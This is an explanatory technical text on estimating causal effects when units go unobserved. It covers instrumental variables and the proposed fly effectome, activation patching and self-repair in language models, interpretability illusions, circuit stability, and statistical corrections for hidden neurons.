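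A valid instrument must change A, affect B only through A, and share no causes with B. Recording A shows whether the light changes it, and randomising the light ensures it shares no causes with B. It is harder to establish that the light affects B only through A, because recordings of the light, A and B can't reveal a path that bypasses A. If each unit of light also raised C directly by 0.2, the ratio would be 0.39. The calculation also assumes that A's effect is roughly linear, or at least similar from trial to trial.

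Pospisil and colleagues propose using this method to measure how strongly each neuron in a fly's brain affects every other. They call the result the effectome, by analogy with the connectome, the map of the brain's wiring. Each experiment would cover a small group of neurons:

1. Make the chosen neurons sensitive to light and identify them in the connectome.
2. Stimulate them with lasers that flicker randomly and independently, while recording them and other neurons.
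3. Measure the covariance between the light and each stimulated neuron at the same moment.
4. Measure the covariance between the light and every recorded neuron one time step later.
5. Divide the result of step 4 by the result of step 3, using matrices if there are several lasers.

Step 4 covers only the next time step, so it excludes signals that pass through an intermediate neuron, which take at least two steps. This is meant to isolate direct connections, which most stimulation experiments can't do. But the method requires recordings as fast as the synapses. The simulations used one-millisecond steps, far shorter than the interval between images in typical calcium recordings.

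In the simulation of two unconnected neurons with a shared drifting input, where regression produced a false connection, this method's estimate converged to zero. Estimating the effects was much harder in a simulation of 121,327 fly neurons. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs are wired together, so nearly all the true effects are zero, and the small random errors in estimating them add up. Even with the longest simulated recording, the raw estimates explained none of the variation in the true effects.

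Pospisil and colleagues therefore used the connectome as a prior, a starting assumption that data can override. The prior pulls each estimate towards a value proportional to the number of synapses, or strongly towards zero where there are none. This cut the error at least tenfold, but the test favoured the method because the researchers drew the true effects from the prior itself, with some random variation. They also showed that, with enough data, the estimates reach the right answer even when the prior is completely wrong.

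To decide which neurons to study first, they looked for the patterns of activity that the wiring should sustain most strongly. The ten strongest patterns involve about 50 neurons each, and the next 90 involve about 500 each. As of 2024 the effectome was still a proposal. The necessary techniques existed separately, but nobody had combined them in a fly. Real neurons are nonlinear, so each estimate would apply only to the state the brain was in during the measurement.

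### Patching activity in a language model

In a language model, a researcher can overwrite an activation exactly, without directly altering other units, and run the same prompt with and without the change. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that researchers can't make this comparison in a drug trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

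Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change in the input into the part that passes through a chosen component, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender stereotypes in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The direct and indirect effects use the same measure but mix the two prompts:

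| Effect | Word in the prompt | Mediator's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Total | man | As "man" produces it |
| Direct | man | Held at its value for "nurse" |
| Indirect | nurse | Set to its value for "man" |

In the earlier network where A excites B and also excites H, which inhibits B, the direct effect of A on B is 0.5 and the indirect effect through H is −0.72. These add up to the total effect, −0.22, because the network is linear. Direct and indirect effects needn't add up in a language model, but Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they nearly did. They also found that changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect on a test of pronouns as changing all of them.

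Activation patching is the most common form of this experiment. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe it as a way of measuring the indirect effect. A standard example is indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right name:

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
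2. Choose a corrupted prompt with a different answer, for example by making Mary the one who gives the drink.
3. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations from the clean run.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activity with its clean value and let later components respond.
5. Calculate how much of the clean score has returned:

```
recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)
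```

If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score −3 and the patched score 1.5, the recovery is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, and the result may be very different. Suppose either of two heads can produce the right answer alone. Corrupting one head in the clean run has no effect, because the other still works, but restoring one head in the corrupted run recovers the whole score. Corrupting a head tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

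The name-mover heads of GPT-2 Small, which copy the right name to the output, behave much like this. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, restored three of them and recovered 96 per cent of the clean score. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three main name movers changes the score by only 0.28, about 11 per cent of the original 2.57.

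### Compensation by other components

Removing a component, known as ablation, usually means replacing its output with zero, its average or its output on unrelated text. Ablating three name movers does little damage because other heads compensate for them. "Interpretability in the Wild", the 2022 paper that first mapped this circuit, had already reported such backup heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer, and how far that logit fell when they removed the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers also use the layer's output. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more,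 while late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

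Perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation for removing a head didn't involve any other head or neuron. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides its activity by a factor that measures the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually makes that factor smaller, which increases the remaining contributions to the logits. If the factor falls by 2 per cent, a logit of 10 gains about 0.2.

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of a model's gain from repeated text, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in the medium and large versions of GPT-2. A small loss could mean that other heads compensated for the removed ones, or that they had been doing the same job all along.

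*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from the small model Pythia-410M one at a time. With each removal, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that normally suppress the copied word suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost stopped. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't trigger the backups, so the signal that activates them must reach them indirectly.

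Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component to any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their method first removes the main heads, then measures how much more each remaining head matters. With the name movers removed, it separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

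### Backup or counterweight

When a network compensates for switching off a unit, the compensation may come from a component that was already opposing that unit. In the network of A, H and B, switching off A when its activity is 1 removes its direct contribution of 0.5 to B. It also stops A from exciting the inhibitory unit H, and this raises B by 0.72, for a net rise of 0.22. By Rushing and Nanda's definition this is a self-repair of 0.72, although no weight has changed and no backup has switched on.

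Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the signal that separated true from false. They varied these neurons' signal in steps, from normal strength through zero to its opposite, and measured how much other units contributed to the answer at each step. If a backup switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump, whereas the contribution of a standing counterweight should change in a straight line.

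Of the 81 testable units, 68 responded reliably and linearly, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others to within about 9 per cent of its range. On the name-mover task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads also opposed the main heads. The units in the four models were chosen for their association with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other units. A few measurements within the normal range also can't rule out every other smooth curve.

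Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. This doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a unit that opposes the signal in exact proportion also makes the joint damage larger than the sum.

A small effect from removing a unit doesn't show that the unit does little. A researcher can measure the unit's direct contribution by removing it while holding every later component at its original value, which is possible in a language model but not in a brain.

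### Patching along one direction

A researcher can also patch only the part of a layer's activity that lies along one direction, to test whether that direction represents a feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

Consider a model whose output should equal its input *x*. The signal reaches the output by some other route, and the layer under study has two neurons:

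```
neuron 1 = x      (has no effect on the output)
neuron 2 = 0      (would add twice its activity to the output)

output = x + 2 × neuron 2
```

Neuron 1 contains information about *x* but isn't connected to the output, while neuron 2 is connected but dormant. A researcher suspects that *x* is stored along the diagonal, the direction made of equal parts of both neurons. They run the model with *x* = 1 and replace the diagonal part of the activity with the diagonal part from a run with *x* = 5.

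| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with *x* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run with *x* = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First run, diagonal part from the second | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| First run, both neurons from the second | 5 | 0 | 1 |

This layer normally contributes nothing to the output, so replacing the full values of both neurons has no effect. Patching only the diagonal part does change the output. The diagonal part of (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), and that of (5, 0) is (2.5, 2.5), so the patch adds 2 to both neurons. This activates neuron 2, which adds 4 to the output. The output is now exactly what it would be for *x* = 5, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model stores *x* along the diagonal.

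Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 Small on the name task, and in tests of factual recall. Researchers often find directions by searching for the one whose patch best produces the intended change, and this search doesn't rule out directions that act through dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the technique, and they show a case on the name task where it worked because earlier analysis had already located the feature.

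In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations researchers would want to accept, and that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions.

To illustrate the first objection, suppose both neurons equal *x*, and neuron 1 adds its activity to the output while neuron 2 subtracts its activity. Their contributions cancel, but neuron 1 does push the output up, and patching it from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. Yet neuron 1 fits the definition of an illusion, because its direction is an equal mixture of the neurons' sum, which varies with *x* but has no effect on the output, and their difference, which affects the output but is always zero.

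Apart from scale, this is the first example with the axes turned by 45 degrees. Whether a patch has activated a dormant pathway or revealed a real signal that a neighbour normally cancels can't be determined from the activations and the output, because it depends on how the rest of the network is built. If separate components write the two opposing signals, the cancellation is part of the mechanism and the direction fairly describes one side of it. Patching the whole layer as well takes little extra compute, and if the direction has a far larger effect than the layer containing it, one of these two explanations is needed.

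### Bias and sampling noise

More trials don't correct any of these errors, just as longer recordings don't correct omitted-variable bias. Many patching studies also use too few prompts to measure even the quantity they are estimating.

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching single connections in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. The effect of a connection typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. Fast gradient-based approximations, which most studies of larger models use, often varied by more than their average. Averaging over 100 prompts would still bring the error down to about 5 per cent for the exact method and 10 per cent or more for the approximation.

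These averages become a problem when researchers use them to select a circuit, because a small change can move a connection across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues resampled the same prompts 100 times, repeating some and leaving out others, and selected a circuit from each sample. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8.

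The choice of method mattered even more. On a task that requires a model to name a later year, two versions of the same procedure found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only 3 in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either one. Méloux and colleagues caution that this kind of instability is consistent with several circuits explaining a behaviour equally well, but doesn't prove it.

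Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. On the name task, 357 tests were enough to establish that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers more than 95 per cent of the clean score on average. With a simpler, more cautious formula, 2,000 tests were not enough.

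The answer also depends on which interventions the researcher averages over. Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits, reduced one layer from 512 units to 256, and then swapped some units' values between images in both versions. The reduced network agreed with the original 98 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 56 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

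Asiaee says that the method doesn't address whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. In the two-neuron example, every diagonal patch gives a recovery of exactly 1, so the method would soon give a very narrow interval for a pathway that the model never uses.

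## Estimating hidden contributions from recorded activity

Researchers often cannot intervene, for example because the recordings are years old or no available tool can reach the units one at a time. They then have to judge from the recorded activity alone how much the unrecorded units contributed. The model's fit can be a misleading guide, although one might expect a model that lacks something important to predict badly.

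### Why a good fit proves little

In the network of A, B and C, the hidden unit C contributes 0.5 × C to B. If we regress B on A alone, 0.4 × A of this contribution goes into A's slope, and the remaining 0.5 × leftover looks like noise. These parts have variances of 0.16 and 0.09, so only about a third of the variance from C makes the fit worse. If C drove A with a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.8, the bias in A's slope would rise from 0.40 to 0.49, while the variance of the noise from C would fall from 0.09 to 0.01. As a hidden unit's activity follows a recorded unit's more closely, the bias grows and the hidden unit adds less noise to the fit.

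Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, derive the general rule for a standard model of spiking. In this model each input is either on or off, and the logarithm of the odds that the output neuron fires is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the neuron's real response also includes terms that the model leaves out, such as an extra boost when two particular inputs are on together. If these terms are weak, they shift the fitted weights by approximately

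```
fitted weights − true weights = (I_FF)^-1 × I_FG × λ
```

- λ is the strength of the omitted terms.
- I_FG measures how the included terms vary together with the omitted ones.
- I_FF measures how the included terms vary among themselves.

I_FF and I_FG are averages over the input patterns that occurred in the recording. I_FF⁻¹ I_FG is the slope of the omitted terms on the included ones, so this is the omitted-variable formula again. The model absorbs whatever part of the omitted terms its own terms can predict, and only the rest worsens the fit. If the included terms predict the omitted ones perfectly, the fit does not worsen at all. For example, if input 3 is on exactly when inputs 1 and 2 are both on, a model with a weight on input 3 fits as well as a model with an interaction between 1 and 2, and more data from the same conditions cannot distinguish them.

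Inputs that are usually off make absorption more likely. If an input is on a fraction *p* of the time, then

```
covariance of (deviation 1 × deviation 2) with deviation 1
      = (1 − 2p) × covariance of input 1 and input 2
```

where a deviation is an input's distance from its own average. The product on the left is the interaction, and the formula gives how much of it looks like input 1 acting alone. The factor is 0 for an input that is on half the time, but about 0.97 for a typical neuron in the hippocampal recording that Safaai and Sabatini examined, because such neurons are silent in almost every time bin.

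In one study, a simulated neuron had 32 on-off inputs and responded only to 120 particular pairs of them, not to any single input. An additive model, which gives each input a weight and includes no interactions, still captured some of the information that the true rule gives about the neuron's firing. It captured 4 per cent with uncorrelated inputs, 42 per cent at a correlation setting of 0.5, and 84 per cent at 0.9. With inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, it captured none at any setting. A model that included the pairs predicted new data better in every case, so a researcher who tried including them would have detected the interactions.

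### Changing the weights on input states

The reason an additive model can succeed for the wrong reason is easiest to see with two inputs. Suppose a neuron fires as follows:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Neuron fires | Additive model fitted to the first three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10% | 10% |
| On | Off | 50% | 50% |
| Off | On | 50% | 50% |
| On | On | 10% | 90% |

The neuron responds to either input alone but not to both. If both inputs are hardly ever on together, the last row barely affects the fit, and the additive model looks excellent. Safaai and Sabatini's test makes the rare rows count:

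1. Estimate the response table, the second-to-last column above, from the recording.
2. Keep the table fixed and change how much each row counts. The rows count first as often as they occurred, then as often as they would if the inputs were independent, then all equally.
3. Refit the additive model under each weighting and calculate what share of the explainable information it captures.

With equal weights, the best additive model for this neuron predicts 30 per cent in every row, so it captures none of the variation. For a neuron that adds up its inputs, the additive model captures a high share of the variation under all three weightings.

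Safaai and Sabatini applied the test to a public recording of 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus. C. W. Lynn had earlier found that additive models predicted more than 99.8 per cent of the rates at which small groups of neurons in this recording fired together, to within experimental error. Safaai and Sabatini built 776 tables, each with one output neuron, three input neurons and eight rows. In 674 of them, the additive model captured at least half of the explainable information. With equal weights, 324 of the 674 fell below half. None of 13,480 tables simulated from additive neurons fell below half in the same way, so chance doesn't explain the drop.

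Safaai and Sabatini stress that these tables are not a random sample of the hippocampus. They picked input neurons that tended to be active with the output neuron, which favours both good additive predictions and absorption. The 48 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many hippocampal neurons respond to combinations of inputs. When they chose inputs without regard to the output, 350 of 3,000 tables passed the first threshold, and 259 of those failed with equal weights. Even this sample included only inputs that were often active together.

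Equal weighting is also a severe test, because the rarest row in a typical table occurred 0.3 per cent of the time but received 12.5 per cent of the weight. Under the milder weighting, which treats the inputs as independent, the median share fell only from 75 to 68 per cent, compared with 46 per cent under equal weights. The additive model still describes well how the hippocampus behaved during the recording, but it is weak evidence about how its neurons combine their inputs.

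The test can reveal missing interactions among recorded units, but not a missing unit, because the response table already averages over everything hidden. In the three-unit network, B's average is 0.7 × A at every value of A, so weighting those values differently would still give 0.7. Correcting for C requires either data on C or an assumption about it.

### Recording different neurons at different times

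Current instruments can't record every neuron at once, but a researcher may not need them to. Linear regression uses only the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair, and different sessions can supply different pairs. In the three-unit network, one session might record A with B (covariance 0.7), another A with C (0.8), and a third B with C (0.74). When C is included in the regression, A's weight is

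```
(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.74) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.108 / 0.36 = 0.3
```

This is the true effect, although no session recorded all three units.

Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, built a method on this idea. The name comes from shotgun sequencing, which reads a genome in random fragments and reassembles them. The method needs a microscope that can switch quickly between groups of cells:

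1. Choose a random block of neurons and film it fast enough to detect individual spikes, at least 30 images per second.
2. Switch to another block, and continue until every pair of neurons has appeared together many times.
3. Calculate each neuron's firing rate and each pair's covariance, both at the same moment and one time step apart, using only the moments when both neurons were in view.
4. Find the connection weights that best explain these numbers, with a penalty that favours few connections.

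Rates and covariances would not usually be enough to fit a model of spiking neurons, because these neurons aren't linear. Soudry and colleagues show that in a large network the total input to each neuron is roughly normally distributed, and that the fit of their spiking model then depends almost entirely on rates and covariances.

In one simulation, 16 of 50 neurons had no connections with one another but shared inputs from the other 34. When the researchers recorded only those 16, the analysis produced many false connections, even with 500 million time steps. The false connections disappeared when they spread the same amount of recording over random groups of 16. In a more realistic simulation of 50 neurons over 5.5 hours, recording only two neurons at a time still gave estimated weights that correlated at 0.84 with the true ones. The estimates had the wrong sign for only 4 of 448 connections.

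The method's wide coverage requires long recordings. If each neuron is in view a fifth of the time, a given pair is in view together only a twenty-fifth of the time. The required duration therefore grows with the inverse square of the share recorded, so halving the share quadruples it. It also grows with the number of neurons. In a simulation of 1,000 neurons, again lasting 5.5 hours, the method detected 99.9 per cent of typical excitatory connections with every neuron in view, 35 per cent with a fifth in view and 16 per cent with a tenth. Stronger connections were easier to detect. A researcher who only wants the inputs to one neuron can keep that neuron permanently in view, and the required duration then grows roughly with the inverse of the share instead of the inverse square.

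Neurons that never enter any block remain hidden and still bias the estimates. The 1,000-neuron simulation included another 200 neurons that the microscope never covered, and these had little effect. A real experiment would leave out far more. Soudry and colleagues' example of a suitable volume, 0.4 by 0.4 by 0.5 millimetres, contains about 8,000 cells, and many of those cells' inputs come from outside it. The connections also have to stay the same for hours while the microscope works through the blocks. Soudry and colleagues tested the method only on simulated neurons. One test used a different neuron model from the one their analysis assumed, another used simulated calcium signals, and both gave reasonable results.

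### Combining recordings from different animals

The same logic can join recordings that other laboratories have already made. Zhang and Takahashi (2026), in *SPIDER*, combine sessions that cover different, partly overlapping sets of brain areas and share no clock. Their method works with frequencies instead of moments in time. For two signals, the cross-spectrum gives how strongly they vary together at each frequency and with what delay, and a researcher can estimate it from any session that includes both. The method has three steps:

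1. For each pair of signals, average the cross-spectra from all sessions that recorded both, and enter the result in one large table.
2. If no session recorded some pair, fill in the gap by assuming that a few shared sources produce most of the activity.
3. Factorise the complete table mathematically to get the influence of each signal on each other one, with all the remaining signals taken into account.

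The signals have to keep the same statistical behaviour within and across sessions. The result measures directed prediction, so a signal missing from the table can still confound it.

The method works well when every pair of units is recorded together in at least one session. Zhang and Takahashi simulated a unit that drove two others with no connection between them. Analysing each pair separately produced a false influence between the two driven units, while combining the data from all the pairs gave almost the same answer as recording all three units at once.

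The second step is much less reliable. If nobody records A and C together, the other two covariances in the three-unit network are consistent with any correlation between A and C from 0.04 to almost 1. Depending on that correlation, A's estimated weight on B could be 0.67, zero or strongly negative, and we can choose among these only by making an assumption. In the simulation of three units, filling in a missing pair reduced the false influence but did not remove it.

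Zhang and Takahashi also took a ten-minute calcium recording of 59 neurons in mouse visual cortex and split it into three blocks, as if three sessions had recorded overlapping groups of neurons. This left 37 per cent of pairs without a shared block. The estimated influences correlated with those from the full recording at 0.86 for pairs that shared a block and 0.26 for pairs that didn't. In simulations with 50 signals, analysing the blocks together gave more accurate estimates for pairs that shared a block than analysing each block separately when up to 72 per cent of pairs were missing, but less accurate ones when 86 per cent were missing.

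Zhang and Takahashi's largest application uses Neuropixels recordings from the International Brain Laboratory's brain-wide map data set, which covers 139 mice. They estimated the influences among 50 areas from 43 sessions in 12 laboratories. The strongest influences matched known anatomical projections with a score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. Because no two mice have the same neurons, Zhang and Takahashi reduced each area to one signal, the strongest pattern shared by its recorded neurons. They kept an area if this pattern explained at least 10 per cent of the variation. The analysis can therefore leave out up to 90 per cent of the variation in an area's recorded activity, in addition to the neurons that nobody recorded.

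### Adding hidden neurons to the model

Some neurons will be missing from every session, but a model can still contain terms for them. Wang and Shojaie (2021), in *Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Point Process Networks with Hidden Nodes*, do this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each spike briefly raises or lowers the firing rates of other neurons:

```
firing rate = background
            + sum over recorded neurons of (β × recent spikes)
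            + sum over hidden neurons of   (δ × recent spikes)
```

A regression on only the recorded neurons estimates β + b, where b is the omitted-variable bias from the hidden ones. The recording alone can't separate the two, so Wang and Shojaie assume that real connections are few and that the hidden neurons affect many of the recorded ones. They don't try to reconstruct the hidden spikes or count the hidden neurons.

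The second assumption helps because it spreads the bias thinly. Suppose C drives several recorded neurons with weight 0.8 each, every one of them has its own noise with variance 0.36, and C also drives B with weight 0.5. If the researcher predicts B from all of these neurons together, each neuron's weight has the following bias:

| Recorded neurons that C drives | Bias in each weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
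| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.006 |

With a hundred such neurons, a genuine connection of 0.3 would stand out clearly. Their method, hp-trim, shrinks the bias further:

1. For each recorded neuron, keep a running total of its recent spikes in which older spikes count less.
2. Find the patterns of activity that these totals share, and rank them by strength.
3. Reduce every pattern stronger than the median to the median, and adjust the activity to be predicted in the same way.
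4. Fit the weights with a penalty that sets most of them to exactly zero.

In the example with ten neurons, the pattern in which all ten rise and fall together contains C's influence and has 19 times the variance of any other pattern. The third step reduces its variance to that of the others.

Wang and Shojaie tested the method on 200 simulated neurons and treated 100 of them as recorded. With 5,000 time steps, it found almost all of the 200 true connections among the recorded neurons, along with about 50 false ones. With the same number of false connections, a model that ignored the hidden neurons found half of the true ones. It found all of them only when it also included about 400 false ones.

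Another method, HIVE, explicitly estimates the hidden neurons' effects and removes them. It needs the number of hidden variables, and it assumes that the pattern of the hidden neurons' connections is unrelated to the pattern of connections among the recorded ones. In tests where both conditions held, HIVE was nearly perfect. When it had to estimate the number of hidden variables, it found about 40 of 100 true connections along with 100 false ones, while hp-trim found all 100 with about 50 false ones. When the pattern assumption failed, HIVE never found more than half of the true connections.

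The hp-trim method is weakest when a hidden neuron drives only one or two of the recorded ones, as C does in the three-unit network. The bias then affects a single weight and looks exactly like a real connection.

Their test on real data can't rule this out. They analysed 25 neurons from a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells, during a ten-second laser pulse. They repeated the analysis with 5, 10 or 15 of these neurons hidden. Every connection in the smaller sets had also appeared in the full set, so they conclude that the method's assumptions probably hold. But any neuron outside the 25 was hidden in all four analyses. If it produced a false connection, it would probably have produced the same one each time. The test shows only that the results don't depend much on which of the 25 neurons are included.

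### Errors that survive a hidden variable

A more common approach is to fit the hidden variable together with everything else. For each neuron, the model then has tuning terms for the stimulus, coupling terms for the other recorded neurons, and a hidden variable for the input they share. This looks like a complete solution, but the three-unit network shows the difficulty. Suppose the researcher includes a hidden variable and even knows that it drives A with weight 0.8. All of these models produce the same variances and the same covariance of 0.7:

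| A's effect on B | Hidden variable's effect on B | Variance of B's own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.23 |

The recordings can't show which row is right. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, prove that linear models with tuning, coupling and a hidden variable generally have infinite families of equally good solutions like this one. When they fitted simulated data, starting from 30 random points, they got nearly the same wrong answer every time, with coupling overestimated and tuning underestimated. Getting the same result from repeated fits is therefore not evidence that the result is right.

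A simpler model that omits the hidden variable shows why the errors tend to go in this direction. Suppose a stimulus drives two unconnected neurons with weight 0.5 each, and a hidden input gives their remaining activity a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. Predicting one neuron from the other and the stimulus gives a false coupling of 0.3. Because the other neuron also responds to the stimulus, this coupling accounts for some of the stimulus's effect, and the tuning estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35.

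This casts some doubt on the 15 per cent drop in tuning that Stevenson found in visual cortex. The drop came mostly from fluctuations the neurons shared. If a hidden source produced these fluctuations, they would also inflate the coupling, so part of the drop may be an error in the larger model.

Sachdeva and colleagues' remedy is to decide first which coupling and tuning terms are zero, and then estimate the others. They prove that the solution is unique if there are at least as many zeros as hidden variables and the hidden variables' effects on the other neurons meet a further condition. In the three-unit case, one known zero is enough. If a stimulus drives A and the researcher knows that it has no direct effect on B, the stimulus can serve as the instrumental variable D, and the true effect of 0.3 can be recovered.

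In their simulations, combining the hidden variable with an accurate choice of zeros removed the errors. Neither did so alone, and adding a penalty on large weights during the fit didn't help.

The hard part is finding which weights are zero. Sachdeva and colleagues use a separate statistical procedure that selects terms with moderate to good accuracy and tends to keep some it should drop. They consider this the safer mistake, because wrongly dropping a real term creates a new omitted variable. On recordings from visual cortex, auditory cortex and the hippocampus, the usual methods typically gave more coupling and less tuning than theirs did, by amounts that varied between data sets. The true weights in these recordings are unknown, so the comparison shows how much the choice of method matters, while the evidence for which method is closer to the truth comes from simulations.

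### An average correction for unseen units

A researcher who knows nothing about individual hidden units may still be able to estimate their average effect. Dunn and Battistin (2016), in *The appropriateness of ignorance in the inverse kinetic Ising model*, study this in a model from the physics of magnets that also describes neurons. At each time step, every unit is either active or silent, and its probability of being active at the next step depends on the weighted sum of all the units' current states. They compare the weights inferred from some of the units with those from the whole network, and split the difference into two errors.

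Leaving unseen inputs out of a model makes all the estimated weights too small. A unit's response levels off when its total input is very high or very low. Unseen inputs vary the total, so the response is flat more often and each recorded input has less effect on average. A model without the unseen inputs fits this weaker effect with smaller weights. Omitting a variable from a logistic regression shrank the odds ratio in the same way.

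The other error differs for each connection. By the omitted-variable formula, it equals the weights from hidden to recorded units times the slopes from regressing the hidden units on the recorded ones.

Dunn and Battistin's correction deals only with the shrinkage. It requires the inferred weights, the activity of the recorded units and the total number of units in the network:

1. Assume that the hidden units resemble the recorded ones in their activity and in the spread of their weights.
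2. Calculate from this how much unseen input each unit receives.
3. Work out how much this input flattens the unit's response, and scale up its weights to compensate.
4. Repeat with the new weights until they stop changing.

The size of both errors depends on the coupling strength, here meaning the typical size of the total input a unit receives from the others. With a strength of 0.5 and a fifth of the units recorded, their formula implies the uncorrected weights are about 14 per cent too small. The correction multiplies all the inputs to a unit by the same factor, so it doesn't change which looks strongest and can't remove a false connection.

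When coupling is weak, the error left after the correction, relative to a typical weight, is roughly the square of the coupling strength times the square root of the share of units that are hidden. At a strength of 0.1 this is at most 1 per cent, and simulations of 200 units confirmed the estimate. At 0.5 the formula no longer held, but the correction still helped, reducing the error to nearly half in some simulations of 500 units. The correction failed when the strength was 1 and only a small share of the units was visible, because the confounding was then too large to ignore.

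Longer recordings didn't remove the error from the missing units there either. With a strength of 0.5 and a fifth of the units visible, that error exceeded the error from limited data before the simulated recording reached 100,000 time steps.

Brain recordings usually cover a tiny share of the neurons, so whether the correction would work on them depends on the coupling strength. Brinkman and colleagues' evidence for strong coupling in cultured tissue doesn't show whether it would work, because their definition of strong coupling includes every network that Dunn and Battistin simulated, from the one where the correction works almost perfectly to the one where it fails. A researcher would also have to estimate the coupling strength from the recorded weights, which are least trustworthy when the coupling is strong.

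## Sensitivity analysis for hidden units and leakage

Every correction for hidden units rests on assumptions that the recordings can't confirm. Instead of assuming how strong the hidden influence is, a researcher can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If only an implausibly strong influence could do that, the conclusion is fairly safe. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (Dalal, Horng and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case from 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer.

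### Bias as shares of variance

The omitted-variable formula multiplies C's effect on B by the slope of C on A. To use it for sensitivity analysis, the researcher must guess both numbers for an unrecorded unit, and both depend on that unit's scale. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the formula so that the researcher instead guesses shares of variance, which lie between 0 and 1 whatever the unit's scale.

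Write sd for standard deviation and "left over" for whatever remains of a unit's activity after predicting it from A. The two factors are then

```
slope of C on A = r1 × sd(C) / sd(A)
C's weight on B = r2 × sd(B left over) / sd(C left over)
```

where r1 is the correlation between C and A, and r2 is the correlation between the two leftovers. Predicting C from A removes a share r1² of C's variance, so sd(C left over) equals sd(C) × √(1 − r1²). When we multiply the two lines, C's own scale cancels:

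```
bias = r1 × r2 / √(1 − r1²) × sd(B left over) / sd(A)
```

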